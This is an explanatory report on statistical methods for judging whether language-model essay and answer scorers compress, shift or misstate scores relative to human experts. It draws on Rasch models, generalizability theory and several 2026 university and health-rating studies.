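The model's scores look compressed compared with one expert's. With 50 essays, a typical Pitman–Morgan result would be t = −2.1 and p = .04. But the same scores have a slightly wider spread than the scores obtained by averaging 15 experts on each essay. The result changes even though neither the experts nor the model use the scale differently, because averaging k experts divides the variance of their noise by k and also shrinks the variance from tastes they don't share.

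A reference that mixes single scores and averages therefore makes spread harder to study. *iRULER* used the average of its two tutors' scores as the true score, but only 24 of the 96 essays had scores from both. With the numbers in the table, the expert variance would be 5.13 for those 24 essays and 6.25 for the rest. If one tutor was stricter than the other, the scores for the rest would spread out even more, because each tutor scored only half of those essays.

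Noise can't explain much of the difference in spread on the ten essays. Noise in the scores used to make a prediction flattens the prediction line. The line that predicts the model's scores from the expert's has a slope of 0.50, and noise in the expert's scores can only have flattened it, so the model's b is at least half the expert's. The line that predicts the expert's scores from the model's has a slope of 1.81, and noise in the model's scores can only have flattened it, so the expert's b is at least 1.81 times the model's. If their errors are unrelated, the expert's b is therefore between 1.8 and 2.0 times the model's. These limits are close because the correlation is high. With a correlation of 0.5, the upper limit would be four times the lower, and it would be hard to tell compression from noise.

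### Scoring the same work twice

Repeated scoring measures the noise directly. If a scorer marks each essay twice without seeing the earlier scores, half the squared difference between the two marks estimates the noise variance for that essay. Suppose the expert's second scores differ from the first by one point on six of the ten essays, and the model's differ by one point on one essay. Averaged over the ten essays, the noise variance is 6/20 = 0.30 for the expert and 1/20 = 0.05 for the model. Subtracting the noise leaves variances of 4.63 and 1.33, which lowers their ratio only from 3.6 to 3.5, so noise explains almost none of the difference in spread.

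Bland (2010), in *Comparing within-subject variances in a study to compare two methods of measurement*, tests whether two methods are equally noisy, using 17 people who blew twice into each of two devices for measuring breathing. The test squares the difference between each person's two readings on each device, takes logarithms and compares the devices with a paired t-test. The noise variance of the smaller device was estimated at three times that of the larger one, but the 95% interval for this ratio ran from 0.85 to 10.65. Seventeen people are too few to compare noise precisely, as seventeen essays would be.

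Models are easy to rerun, so their noise is much simpler to measure than that of experts. Sunkavalli's results for the Portuguese essays imply that one model's scores from a single run have an average variance of about 20,100 on the 1,000-point scale. About 72% of that comes from differences between essays that the models agree on, 18% from a model's own stable tendencies on particular essays or topics, and 9% from run-to-run noise. The differences that the models agree on may reflect more than quality, such as length if they all reward it.

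Noise can make up a much larger share of the variance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Noise made up 44.7% of the variance in the two models' pooled scores. The paper's separate reliability figures imply lower shares, 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. These shares depend on the items as well as the model, because the same amount of noise is a smaller share of the variance when the answers differ more in quality. Sunkavalli chose essays to cover the range of human scores, so Sunkavalli's 9% doesn't show that those models were steadier.

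Some of the noise in a model's scores depends on the temperature the user sets. Sunkavalli's models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and this setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of their run-to-run variance. At a temperature of zero, one model gave the same scores every time. Removing this noise doesn't change the model's stable preferences, so it can still give the same bad score on every run.

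Finding a scorer's stable tastes requires comparing it with other scorers. In *MÖVE*, ten runs of the same model on the same output had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure. The standard deviation across three different models was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times as large. Some of this larger spread came from differences in level, since one model averaged 0.898 on a measure where another averaged 0.823. Rerunning one model would have missed most of the disagreement. Experts have stable tastes too, so two readings by one expert will make that expert's judgement look more reliable than it is.

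### Ceilings and floors

When a scale has a top score, leniency can look like compression. Suppose a third scorer judges the ten essays exactly as the expert does but adds three points to every score. Because the scale stops at 10, the scores are 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10. Their standard deviation is 1.79, compared with the expert's 2.22. The Pitman–Morgan test gives p = .046, although the two scorers differ only in leniency.

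The average score also limits how large the spread can be. On any bounded scale, the variance (with a divisor of n) can't exceed (top − mean) × (mean − bottom). In the counselling study, GPT-5.5's average of 4.61 for the weakest AI counsellor allows a standard deviation of at most 1.19, while the experts' average of 2.39 allows up to 1.90. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave every session with one counsellor a 5, so its standard deviation there was zero, which doesn't show whether it could tell those sessions apart.

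The limits of the scale also affect the tests. When García-Pérez rounded simulated scores and cut them off at the ends of the scale, the Pitman–Morgan test gave false alarms 3.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it became noticeably worse at detecting real differences in spread. The cut-offs, not the rounding, lowered the false alarm rate. The t-test for means was barely affected.

García-Pérez suggests looking at a scatterplot for signs of this. Reporting the share of each scorer's marks at the top and bottom of the scale also helps. In the ten-essay example, neither scorer gave a 1 or a 10, so a ceiling can't be the reason for the model's narrow spread.

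### Grouping essays by a noisy score

Many studies look for compression by grouping essays as weak, middling or strong according to the expert's score, then comparing the model's average score with the expert's in each group. This method exaggerates compression because of regression to the mean.

For the expert and model with equal b, quality accounts for 4 of the expert's variance of 6.25, or 64%. An essay that the expert scores four points below average will therefore typically be about 2.6 points below average in quality, and the other 1.4 points are random error in the expert's score. The model's score will also be about 2.6 points below average, so the model looks 1.4 points too generous. It will look 1.4 points too harsh on an essay that the expert scores four points above average. The differences have a slope of −0.36 when plotted against the expert's scores, even though the model's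 scores aren't compressed.

Sorting by the average of the two scores, as a Bland–Altman plot does, reduces the false slope to −0.22. Some slope remains because the expert's scores are noisier and so still vary more than the model's. Sorting by a second expert's score brings the expected false slope to zero, because that expert's random errors are unrelated to the first expert's or the model's.

This is why Sunkavalli used two markers' scores to check for compression on the English essays. In the two sets where compression remained, all 11 models showed it. The Portuguese essays had only one human score each, so Sunkavalli treats the gaps there as upper bounds on the real compression.

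The correction is small when the expert is reliable. In the ten-essay example, the differences have a slope of −0.50 against the expert's scores. If the expert's noise variance is 0.30, as in the repeated scoring above, correcting for it changes the slope to about −0.46.

### Modelling the mean and the spread together

The tests so far compare two scorers on one set of essays. A study with several experts, several topics and some missing scores needs a regression, and an ordinary regression models only the mean. A location-scale regression adds a second equation for the spread. In its simplest form, with x equal to 1 for the language model and 0 for the expert, it is:

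score = μ + βx + e

log(standard deviation of e) = γ + δx

β is still the difference in level. The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive and makes e^δ the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the expert's. For the ten essays, δ is −0.64, so the model's standard deviation is e^(−0.64) = 0.53 times the expert's. Researchers can add topic or student group to either equation, for example to see whether a model compresses scores on only one topic. The study of bioscience essays in the next section modelled both the mean and the spread.

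This simple version ignores the pairing. Adding a term uᵢ for each essay's quality, as in the mixed model for score level, fixes this but changes the meaning of δ. The term moves the differences between essays out of e, leaving only taste and noise. A negative δ would then mean that the language model is more consistent than the expert, whereas in the simple version it means that the language model's scores are less spread out. Readers need to know which version a paper used before they can interpret its result.

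Adding uᵢ alone also assumes that every scorer has the same b, which means each scorer's variance must be at least as large as the covariance between scorers. For the ten essays, the covariance is 2.49 and the model's variance is 1.38, so the assumption fits these scores badly. Replacing uᵢ with bⱼuᵢ lets each scorer j stretch or compress the scale.

With two scorers and one reading each, however, the spread of the data provides only three numbers (two variances and a covariance), which is too few to estimate the four unknowns (a value of b and a noise variance for each scorer). With a third scorer, there are six numbers and six unknowns, which is just enough if the scorers' errors are unrelated. The errors of two language models may well be related, so another human expert would be a better third scorer than another model.

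## When models spread their scores less than experts

In the ten-essay example, the AI model's scores ran only from 5 to 8, while the examiner's ran from 2 to 9. Two 2026 studies of university essays and one study of health advice also found that models spread their scores less than human markers did. Noisy human marks and disagreement about which work is better can look much like compression, so not all of the difference is real compression.

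### Psychology essays at three universities

The Cambridge-led project OpRaise tested whether AI could mark psychology essays from three British universities, and published its report, *AI in University Assessment*, in May 2026. (Corsi and colleagues' paper on marking prompts comes from the same project.) For the study, 125 students volunteered 761 essays they had submitted for real assessments between 2022 and 2025, with the official marks out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every essay. The researchers also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table compares that weighted average with the human marks.

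| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average gap (marks) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

British degrees have five bands, from a first (70 and above) down to a fail (below 40). At Manchester Metropolitan, the models and the human markers chose the same band for only about a third of the essays.

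All three models gave marks closer to the middle than the human markers did. On average, they gave essays with a human mark of 75 several points less, and essays with a human mark of 50 several points more. Model and human marks were equal on average somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. OpRaise also calculated a compression score, where 1.0 means that a model's marks are as spread out as the human ones. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham.

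Compression as strong as Gemini's would change some grades even if a model ranked the essays perfectly. If both sets of marks centred on 60, an essay with a human mark of 75 would get about 67, an upper second instead of a first. OpRaise warns that the models are least accurate at the boundaries between grades. That is true of the boundaries for a first and for a pass, but the models and the markers agree best close to the boundary at 60.

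The researchers tested 27 versions of the prompt for each model. To prevent compression, some versions described the expected distribution of marks and told the model not to bunch its marks in the middle. Even the best-performing prompts left the marks compressed. Combining the models didn't help either, because they all compressed their marks. The models also agreed with each other more than with the human markers, and all three gave the same band in 56% of cases.

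### Bioscience essays and a misleading headline

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 first-year bioscience essays at a British university. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, which combined into an overall mark out of 100. Two versions of ChatGPT did the same with four set-ups. The human marks averaged 66.1, and the table shows how far the models' overall marks were above or below that.

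| Set-up | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and rubric only | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Same, with all the essays in one running chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Human marks also supplied | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Human marks and feedback also supplied | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The models' marks were less spread out than the human marks in all eight cases. The standard deviation of their overall marks was 1.5 to 4.5 points lower, and on individual criteria their spread was 28% to 76% of the human spread. The marks from the running chat were the most compressed and also the highest. Kay and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They speculate that the models adjusted their standard as they went along, but they didn't check whether marks rose during the chat.

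Times Higher Education reported the study under the headline *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). The AI averages were higher in seven of the eight cases, although one of those differences (+1.2) was small enough to be due to chance. The headline doesn't hold for the simplest set-up, in which ChatGPT got only an essay and the rubric, because one version was about level with the human markers and the other was stricter. Changing the set-up moved GPT-5.1's average by almost 11 points, more than any gap between a model and the human markers.

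An average also doesn't show that the models usually gave the strongest essays lower marks than the academics did. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), the press release for the study, is closer to the paper on this point. It describes the overall marks as "relatively similar" and emphasizes the differences for individual essays and criteria more.

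Times Higher Education also reports a 40-mark difference between an AI grade and a human one on a single criterion, organisation. For overall marks, the AI was at most 24 points below the human mark and 21 above it.

### Health answers scored near the top of the scale

An Indian study, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), found an even larger difference in spread. It tested how well three AI models answered 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Two LLM evaluators, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, and 23 native speakers who did paid data work rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The human raters weren't clinicians, so the study compares the LLM evaluators with likely users of a health chatbot rather than with experts.

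The study measures spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.29 for the people and 0.04 for the models, about a seventh as large. In a second comparison in the same paper, the values were 0.27 and 0.07, a ratio of about four.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in spread because the models were also more lenient. A higher mean lowers the coefficient of variation even if the standard deviation stays the same. In the ten-essay example, the expert's standard deviation is 1.9 times the model's, but the expert's coefficient of variation is 2.3 times the model's (0.41 versus 0.18).

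The models' averages were close to the maximum, which left little room for spread. The human ratings came from many people, so some of their spread comes from some raters being stricter than others.

One drawback of the models' narrow range was weak agreement with people on individual answers. The models' scores for these had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scores, compared with 0.40 between the two models. Hamna and colleagues report that people penalised missing information and subtle errors that the models tended to overlook. Averaged over all the answers, the models' scores still ranked the three systems in broadly the same order as the human scores did.

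### How much of the compression is real?

OpRaise and Kay and colleagues both looked for compression by comparing model and human marks at different levels of the human mark. Regression to the mean makes this method exaggerate compression (see the previous section). At Cambridge, for example, the correlation was about 0.65, so an essay that the human markers put 15 points above average would typically get about 5 points less from a model whose marks were just as spread out as theirs. That alone could produce the "several points" that OpRaise found.

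The compression scores are better evidence because they compare the two spreads directly, but random error in the human marks can still lower them. The correlations limit how large that error can be. A correlation of 0.65 is possible only if at least 65% of the human standard deviation reflects something other than random error. A noise-free model that used the scale the same way the human markers did would therefore have a compression score of at least 0.65 at Cambridge. Gemini's 0.47 is well below that, so random error in the human marks can't explain all of its compression.

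The same calculation for Nottingham gives a minimum of 0.50. Claude's 0.82 is above it, so noise in the human marks could account for all of Claude's apparent compression there. (These limits are rough. They treat the compression score as a ratio of standard deviations, and they use rank correlations for the three models combined.)

In the bioscience study, most of the pattern seems to come from disagreement about which essays were better. Kay and colleagues calculated that the models would give an essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 points more, and one with a human mark of 80 about 13 points less. Giving every essay 66, regardless of quality, would produce almost the same differences, with the first essay 16 points too high and the second 14 too low.

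In the researchers' regression, the models' marks rose by only 0.038 points for every extra point in the human mark. A model that ranked the essays exactly as the academics did, but with half the spread, would have a slope of 0.5. The models' marks varied between essays and were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the marking, but they were only very weakly related to the human marks.

A narrower spread doesn't show that the models were wrong about the essays. Each essay had only one human mark, and some academics may have been stricter than others. The researchers also used these marks to pick essays that covered a wide range. Some of the extreme marks will have come from unusually harsh or generous markers, which widens the human spread and makes the models' scores look more compressed. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that a mark agreed by several people would be a better reference.

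The same problem affects Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, where the models' average offset went from +62 points on the weakest fifth to −216 on the strongest. The models' scores were less spread out than the human scores, with a standard deviation of about 140 for a typical model and about 180 for the humans. But the correlation between human and model scores was only about 0.5, so models with the full human spread would still have shown about four fifths of this change in offset.

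The English essays are better evidence because Sunkavalli could use a second marker on them to rule out regression to the mean. The table shows how the typical model's offset changed from weak essays to strong ones, where a negative number means compression.

| Essay set | Score range (points) | Change in offset (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 5 | −0.72 | Compression in all 11 models |
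| Set 2 | 5 | About 0 | No compression |
| Set 7 | 12 | −3.28 | Compression in all 11 models |
| Set 8 | 25 | +2.04 | The reverse of compression |

The compression in set 7 is more than a quarter of the score range. In set 8, which consists of long narratives, the same models separated weak and strong essays more than the human marker did. So compression depends on the task and the rubric as well as the model, and finding it on one exam doesn't mean it will appear on another.

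*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on the clock-drawing test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 to 5. The models scored 597 drawings, about 100 for each score clinicians had given. All of the models tended to avoid the ends of the scale, often giving a 1 to drawings that clinicians had scored 0 and a 4 to drawings they had scored 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each score, didn't fix this.

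The researchers also trained ordinary image-recognition models on clinicians' scores for other drawings from the same national survey. The best of these models gave scores distributed much like the human ones, so neither the drawings nor the clinicians' scoring made compression unavoidable. But these models had an advantage, because they had learned from thousands of scored drawings how often clinicians use each number.

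Some language models do use the ends of a scale. In *EuroExec*, DeepSeek's scores were more spread out than the human evaluators'. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored attempted solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while the Qwen models gave most solutions scores close to 10. The comparison has no human scores, so it can't show which spread was more appropriate.

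### Rating several cases at once

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, the economists Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested whether a different way of asking would make a model use more of the scale. They first had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, one at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. With ordinary labels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% got the middle rating and almost nobody got the lowest. Managers in real companies rate their staff in a similar way.

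The economists then defined the ratings by percentiles, so that each covered a fifth of chief executives, from the worst 20% at 1 to the best 20% at 5. The ratings became more spread out, but mostly at the top. The model put 3.4% of the executives in the second-lowest group and only 0.2% in the lowest.

Rating three or five chief executives in the same prompt widened the spread further with both kinds of label. The lowest rating was still rare, at 0.8% of ratings with percentile labels and groups of five.

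In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote 200-word applications for three entry-level jobs. The economists randomly assigned each application a quality level from 1 to 5, and a separate copy of the model rated the applications without access to the levels. With ordinary labels and one application at a time, the model again usually gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3 instead of a 1. With percentile labels and groups of five, it put about 20% of the applications at each level, which was the correct share.

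The average rating moved in opposite directions in the two studies. This table shows the change when the model went from rating one case at a time to rating five together:

| Cases | Ordinary labels | Percentile labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Job applications | −0.27 | −0.49 |

The switch to percentile labels had a similar effect, raising the average by about 0.1 for the chief executives and lowering it by about 0.1 for the applications. Rilke and Sliwka think the direction of the change depends on where the ratings start. The chief executives' ratings were bunched in the middle, and most of the extra spread was upwards. The applications' ratings were already too high, and seeing several applications side by side made the weak ones easier to spot. You therefore can't tell from a wider spread whether a model has become more or less lenient.

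A wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate. Rating five applications together with ordinary labels reduced the average gap between the rating and the assigned quality from about 0.75 points to 0.51. Percentile labels increased the spread but had almost no effect on accuracy. The same model wrote and rated the applications, which may have made the bad ones unusually easy for it to recognise. Real applications could be harder to tell apart.

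Information about the other cases probably helps a model spread its scores. In a third study, GPT-5-mini received objective performance data and the average and spread of all the workers' results, and it used the full percentile scale even when rating one worker at a time. But OpRaise also gave its models information about the distribution of marks, and their marks stayed compressed. Judging an essay is much less clear-cut than comparing one number with an average.

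A drawback of joint scoring is that an item's score can depend on the other items in the prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had nine fairly small open models judge 2,000 items in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into different batches. This changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and short exam answers for the five smallest models, and 6% to 15% for the four larger ones. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed far fewer decisions.

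Overall agreement with the human labels hardly changed, so someone who checked only that figure wouldn't notice the problem. Students might reasonably object if their result depended on whose answers were in the same batch. More than half of the changed decisions remained after repeating the scoring with each batch in a different order and taking a majority vote. Xie and Alanwar recommend scoring ambiguous items one at a time.

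The bioscience study used a different kind of joint scoring, a running chat, which made compression worse. This may be because the model had to mark each essay before seeing the next, so its earlier marks anchored the later ones. In Rilke and Sliwka's groups, the model saw all the cases before rating any. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same work, so this explanation is a guess.

### The numbers on the scale

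Models use only a small part of a long scale, so lengthening the scale may not make their scores much more varied. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible numbers, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

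That count is still too high, because the models used some of these numbers far more than others. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of levels, which is 1 divided by the chance that two randomly chosen items have the same score. In the ten-essay example, this gives 7.1 for the expert and 3.8 for the model. For the chatbot answers, the 0-to-100 scale had about twenty times as many numbers as the 1-to-5 scale but only two to three times as many effective levels (between 7 and 10, compared with about 3 to 4).

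The format explained 97% of the variation in how often scores were tied, while the choice of model explained less than 1%. Having more levels helps pick out the best answers, but the number of levels doesn't determine the spread. For example, a scorer who gives only 1s and 10s uses two levels but has a very large standard deviation.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* is more useful for comparing models with people because twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human and model scores (intraclass correlation) was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

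These differences are small, and the best scale depended on the task. The 0–10 scale did best for open-ended chatbot answers and the 0–100 scale for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, though each task had only 25 items. The intraclass correlation also doesn't show whether the 0–5 scale improved agreement by bringing the models' spread closer to the human one or by reducing a difference in leniency.

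Changing the numbers on a rating scale can also change the level of the scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had models rate texts on scales with 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. After conversion to a common scale, changing the number of points moved the scores by 0.098 on average and put 18.2% of the texts in a different category. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), changing only the scale's numbers lowered the average score on one chatbot test by up to 7.5 points, while several irregular scales raised averages. Anyone who changes a scale to widen the spread therefore needs to measure the model's leniency again.

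## Statistical models that separate severity from the quality of the work

Comparing average scores works well when every scorer has scored every essay on every criterion. Suppose two experts share the ten essays instead. The examiner scores essays 1 to 6 and gives them an average of 4.0. A colleague who is exactly one point stricter scores essays 5 to 10 and gives them 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8, an average of 5.8. The averages make the stricter colleague look almost two points more lenient.

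Essays 5 and 6, which both experts read, show the real difference. The examiner gave them 5 and 6, and the colleague gave them 4 and 5. Adjusting for that one-point gap puts all ten essays on the same standard. The statistical models in this section extend this idea by using every overlap between scorers, including indirect ones (A shares essays with B, and B with C), to estimate each scorer's strictness and each essay's quality together.

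Missing scores cause similar problems, as do rubrics with several criteria. A scorer who skipped the weakest essays will look lenient, and one who mostly scored a difficult criterion will look severe.

The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a tutorial by Thomas Eckes, uses data from a test of German as a foreign language. Eighteen raters scored essays on three criteria, using four levels numbered 2 to 5. Raters 10 and 14 gave almost the same average score, 3.48 and 3.45, but rater 14 had received better essays. With essay quality adjusted for, a typical essay would get 3.94 from rater 10 and 3.15 from rater 14, a difference of about four fifths of a level.

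### The many-facet Rasch model

That adjustment came from a many-facet Rasch model. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the essay, the scorer or the criterion. The model compares two adjacent scores, k and k − 1:

log(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = item quality − scorer severity − dimension difficulty − threshold k

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the higher score, in units called logits. Item quality is how good the essay is, whoever scores it. Scorer severity is a scorer's tendency to give lower scores, which reduces the log-odds. Dimension difficulty is how hard it is to do well on a criterion, and it also reduces the log-odds. For example, it may be harder to do well on argumentation than on punctuation. Each step on the scale has its own threshold, and scorers rarely take a step with a high threshold.

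If the four terms on the right add up to zero, the odds are even, and a scorer choosing between a 3 and a 4 has a 50% chance of giving the 4. For a scorer who is one logit more severe, the log-odds are −1, so the odds are e⁻¹ = 0.37 and the chance of a 4 is 0.37/1.37, or 27%. The strictest and most lenient language models in Sunkavalli's Portuguese data were 2.72 logits apart, enough to lower a 50% chance to 6%.

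The number of points that a logit of severity takes off a score depends on the quality of the essay. On a four-point scale with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, one extra logit of severity lowers the expected score of a middling essay from 2.5 to 2.0, but that of a very good essay only from 3.7 to 3.4, because the very good essay is already close to the top of the scale. Subtracting the same number of points from every score would not account for this.

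A Rasch model, like a mixed model, can handle missing scores, but the results are reliable only if the reasons scores are missing are unrelated to what those scores would have been. If a scorer skips the essays they particularly dislike, the model will underestimate that scorer's severity.

### Choosing the zero

If you add one logit to the quality of every essay and to the severity of every scorer, the changes cancel and the predictions stay the same. The data therefore can't determine where zero severity lies, so researchers have to choose it. The Council of Europe tutorial sets the average severity of the 18 raters to zero, so a "severe" rater is stricter than the group's average. If the whole group were too generous, its average severity would still be zero. Sunkavalli instead set the severity of the human scores to zero, so "severe" means stricter than those scores.

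The same problem arises when raters have no essays in common. If the expert scores only essays 1 to 5 and the language model scores only essays 6 to 10, raising the estimated quality of the last five essays and the estimated severity of the language model by the same amount doesn't change the predicted scores. Adding more essays that only one of them scores wouldn't help, but having both score a few of the same essays would. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five ratings per item, but warns that repeated ratings aren't enough if some groups of raters never score the same items as the others.

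### What thresholds say about the middle of the scale

Two scorers can have the same severity and still use the scale differently. Suppose one has thresholds at −2, 0 and 2 on the four-point scale, and the other has them at −4, 0 and 4. For an essay two logits above the middle, the first scorer has a 47% chance of giving the top score and the second only 11%. Their expected scores for this essay are 3.4 and 3.0. For an essay two logits below the middle, they are 1.6 and 2.0.

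When a scorer overuses the middle scores, those scores cover a wider range of quality, so the lower thresholds drop and the upper ones rise. A large standard deviation among a scorer's thresholds is therefore a sign of this pattern, called central tendency. Detecting it requires estimating separate thresholds for each scorer. The simplest version of the model gives all scorers the same thresholds, so it can correct for strictness but not for overuse of the middle scores.

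*Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) uses a version that also multiplies the thresholds by a number specific to each scorer. A number above 1 pushes the thresholds apart, and a number below 1 pulls them together. In earlier data from writing and speaking tests, correcting for central tendency as well as severity moved test takers an average of about five places in the writing ranking and three in the speaking ranking. This change is small for most people but could matter to someone near a cut-off.

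### What poor fit means

The model predicts a score for every combination of essay, scorer and criterion, and fit statistics measure how far the real scores are from the predictions. The usual two, infit and outfit, average the squares of these differences for each scorer, scaled so that both should be close to 1. Outfit reacts strongly to a few very unexpected scores, while infit gives more weight to the scores that are most informative. Researchers commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, though some use a narrower range of about 0.7 to 1.3.

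A high infit value means a scorer is erratic. In the German test, rater 15 had an infit of 1.39, so the squared differences between the rater's scores and the model's predictions were 39% larger than expected. The model can correct for severity because it is a steady tendency, but it can't correct for a scorer whose standard keeps changing. A low value means the scores are too predictable. The rater may be choosing middle scores to be safe, giving every criterion the same mark, or conferring with a colleague.

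Jin and Eckes found that a low infit doesn't reliably indicate central tendency. They describe a rater who gives one person an average score on each of ten traits that differ widely in difficulty. The model expects the scores to vary, so this very cautious rater has an infit *above* 1. In their simulations, the spread of the thresholds and the plain standard deviation of the scores were better signs.

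Scorers can fit the model well without agreeing. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters who differ in severity should give the same comment different ratings, as long as each applies their own standard consistently. Agreement also doesn't show that scores are right. In the German test, raters 13 and 16 had a correlation of 0.84 and a weighted kappa of 0.67, but they were the two strictest of the 18 raters, so the scores they agreed on were low for the group.

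Poor fit can also mean that the model is too simple. The standard version assumes that all scorers separate good work from bad equally well, and that each scorer is equally severe with every essay. Neither assumption suits the compressed scores in the ten-essay example. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) relaxes both. It also allows a score to depend on the quality of the item rated just before, and a scorer's ability to separate good work from bad to change over a session. This version might suit language models that mark essays one after another in a running chat, though nobody seems to have tried this yet. It has many more numbers to estimate, so it needs far more data than ten essays provide.

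Sunkavalli used a Rasch model mainly to describe severity, and also reported the results in points. The audit used a different method to assess how much severity matters in practice.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory splits the variance of a set of scores according to where it comes from. It then uses the parts to predict how reliable scores would be under different plans, such as using more scorers or repeating the scoring. These are the components for Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, on their 1,000-point scale:

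| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essay question | 836 | Answers to some questions score higher |
| Essay, within a question | 13,716 | Differences between essays that the models agree on |
| Model | 4,048 | Some models are stricter overall |
| Model by question | 245 | A model is stricter on some questions than on others |
| Model by essay | 3,471 | A model has its own stable view of a particular essay |
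| Replication | 1,877 | Scores change from run to run |

The standard deviation is about 64 points for differences in overall severity between models, 59 for additional differences on particular essays, and 43 for noise between runs. Severity hardly depends on the question, so a model that is strict on one question is usually strict on the others.

Suppose a school picks one of these models at random and has it score each answer to a single essay question once. How reliable are the scores? It depends on what the school wants to do with them. If it only needs to put the essays in order, the reliability is:

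13,716 / (13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877) = 0.72

If the scores themselves matter, for example because 600 is a pass, it is:

13,716 / (13,716 + 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877) = 0.59

The typical error is about 73 points when comparing essays and 98 points for the scores themselves. The difference comes from severity. A strict model lowers every essay's score, so neither its general strictness nor its extra strictness on the essay question changes the order. But a student near the pass mark can fail because the school happened to pick a strict model.

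The higher figure applies only if the same model scores all the essays. If the school sent each essay to a different random model, severity would affect the ranking as well, and the ranking's reliability would also be 0.59.

The same components show what the school would gain from more scoring:

| Plan | Ordering essays | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| One model, three runs | 0.77 | 0.62 |
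| Three models, one run each | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Using three models takes about as many runs as using one model three times, but it gives much more reliable absolute scores. With one model, the reliability of absolute scores could not exceed 0.64 even with unlimited runs, because more runs don't remove the model's severity. The estimated gain from three models is somewhat optimistic, since the calculation treats them as independent draws from a wider population, and three versions of Claude Sonnet probably have more similar scoring tendencies than independent draws would.

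These figures also depend on the essays and the models. The audit covered only eight questions, and Sunkavalli chose the essays by their human scores, so a different selection would change the essay variance and every figure in the table. The coefficients measure how well one model's score represents what the whole group of models would give, not agreement with human markers, which was much weaker.

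Sunkavalli reports higher reliabilities for the narrower question of how well a model reproduces its own scores. Nine of the 12 models reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. This calculation counts only run-to-run noise as error. It treats the model's severity, and its tendency to score particular essays higher or lower, as part of the score. Which model the school uses still matters a lot, though a reader who sees "reliability above 0.80" could easily think otherwise.

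### Teachers' answers about classroom videos

*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) provides one of the clearest examples of a lenient language model. To assess how well science teachers understand the teaching of their subject, the study had 187 of them watch three classroom videos. For each video, they wrote what they noticed about the students' ideas (the first task) and about how the teacher in the video responded to those ideas (the second). Three trained people, an older machine-learning system and GPT-4 scored every answer 0 or 1.

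The researchers fitted a Rasch model with random effects for teachers, videos and scorers, much like the mixed models for a difference in level. The paper calls the scorers' estimates "severity", but a higher number means a more *lenient* scorer:

| Scorer | Students' ideas | Teacher's response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.93 | +5.19 |
| Human rater BD | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| Human rater ZB | −0.23 | −0.70 |
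| Human rater AG | −0.28 | −1.27 |
| Machine-learning system | −0.37 | −1.60 |

GPT-4 was the most lenient scorer on both tasks and the machine-learning system was the strictest, with the three human raters in between. The machine-learning system was only slightly stricter than the strictest human, but GPT-4 was far more lenient than all the other scorers. An answer with a 50% chance of getting a 1 from the average human rater would have about a 76% chance of getting a 1 from GPT-4 on the first task and more than a 99% chance on the second.

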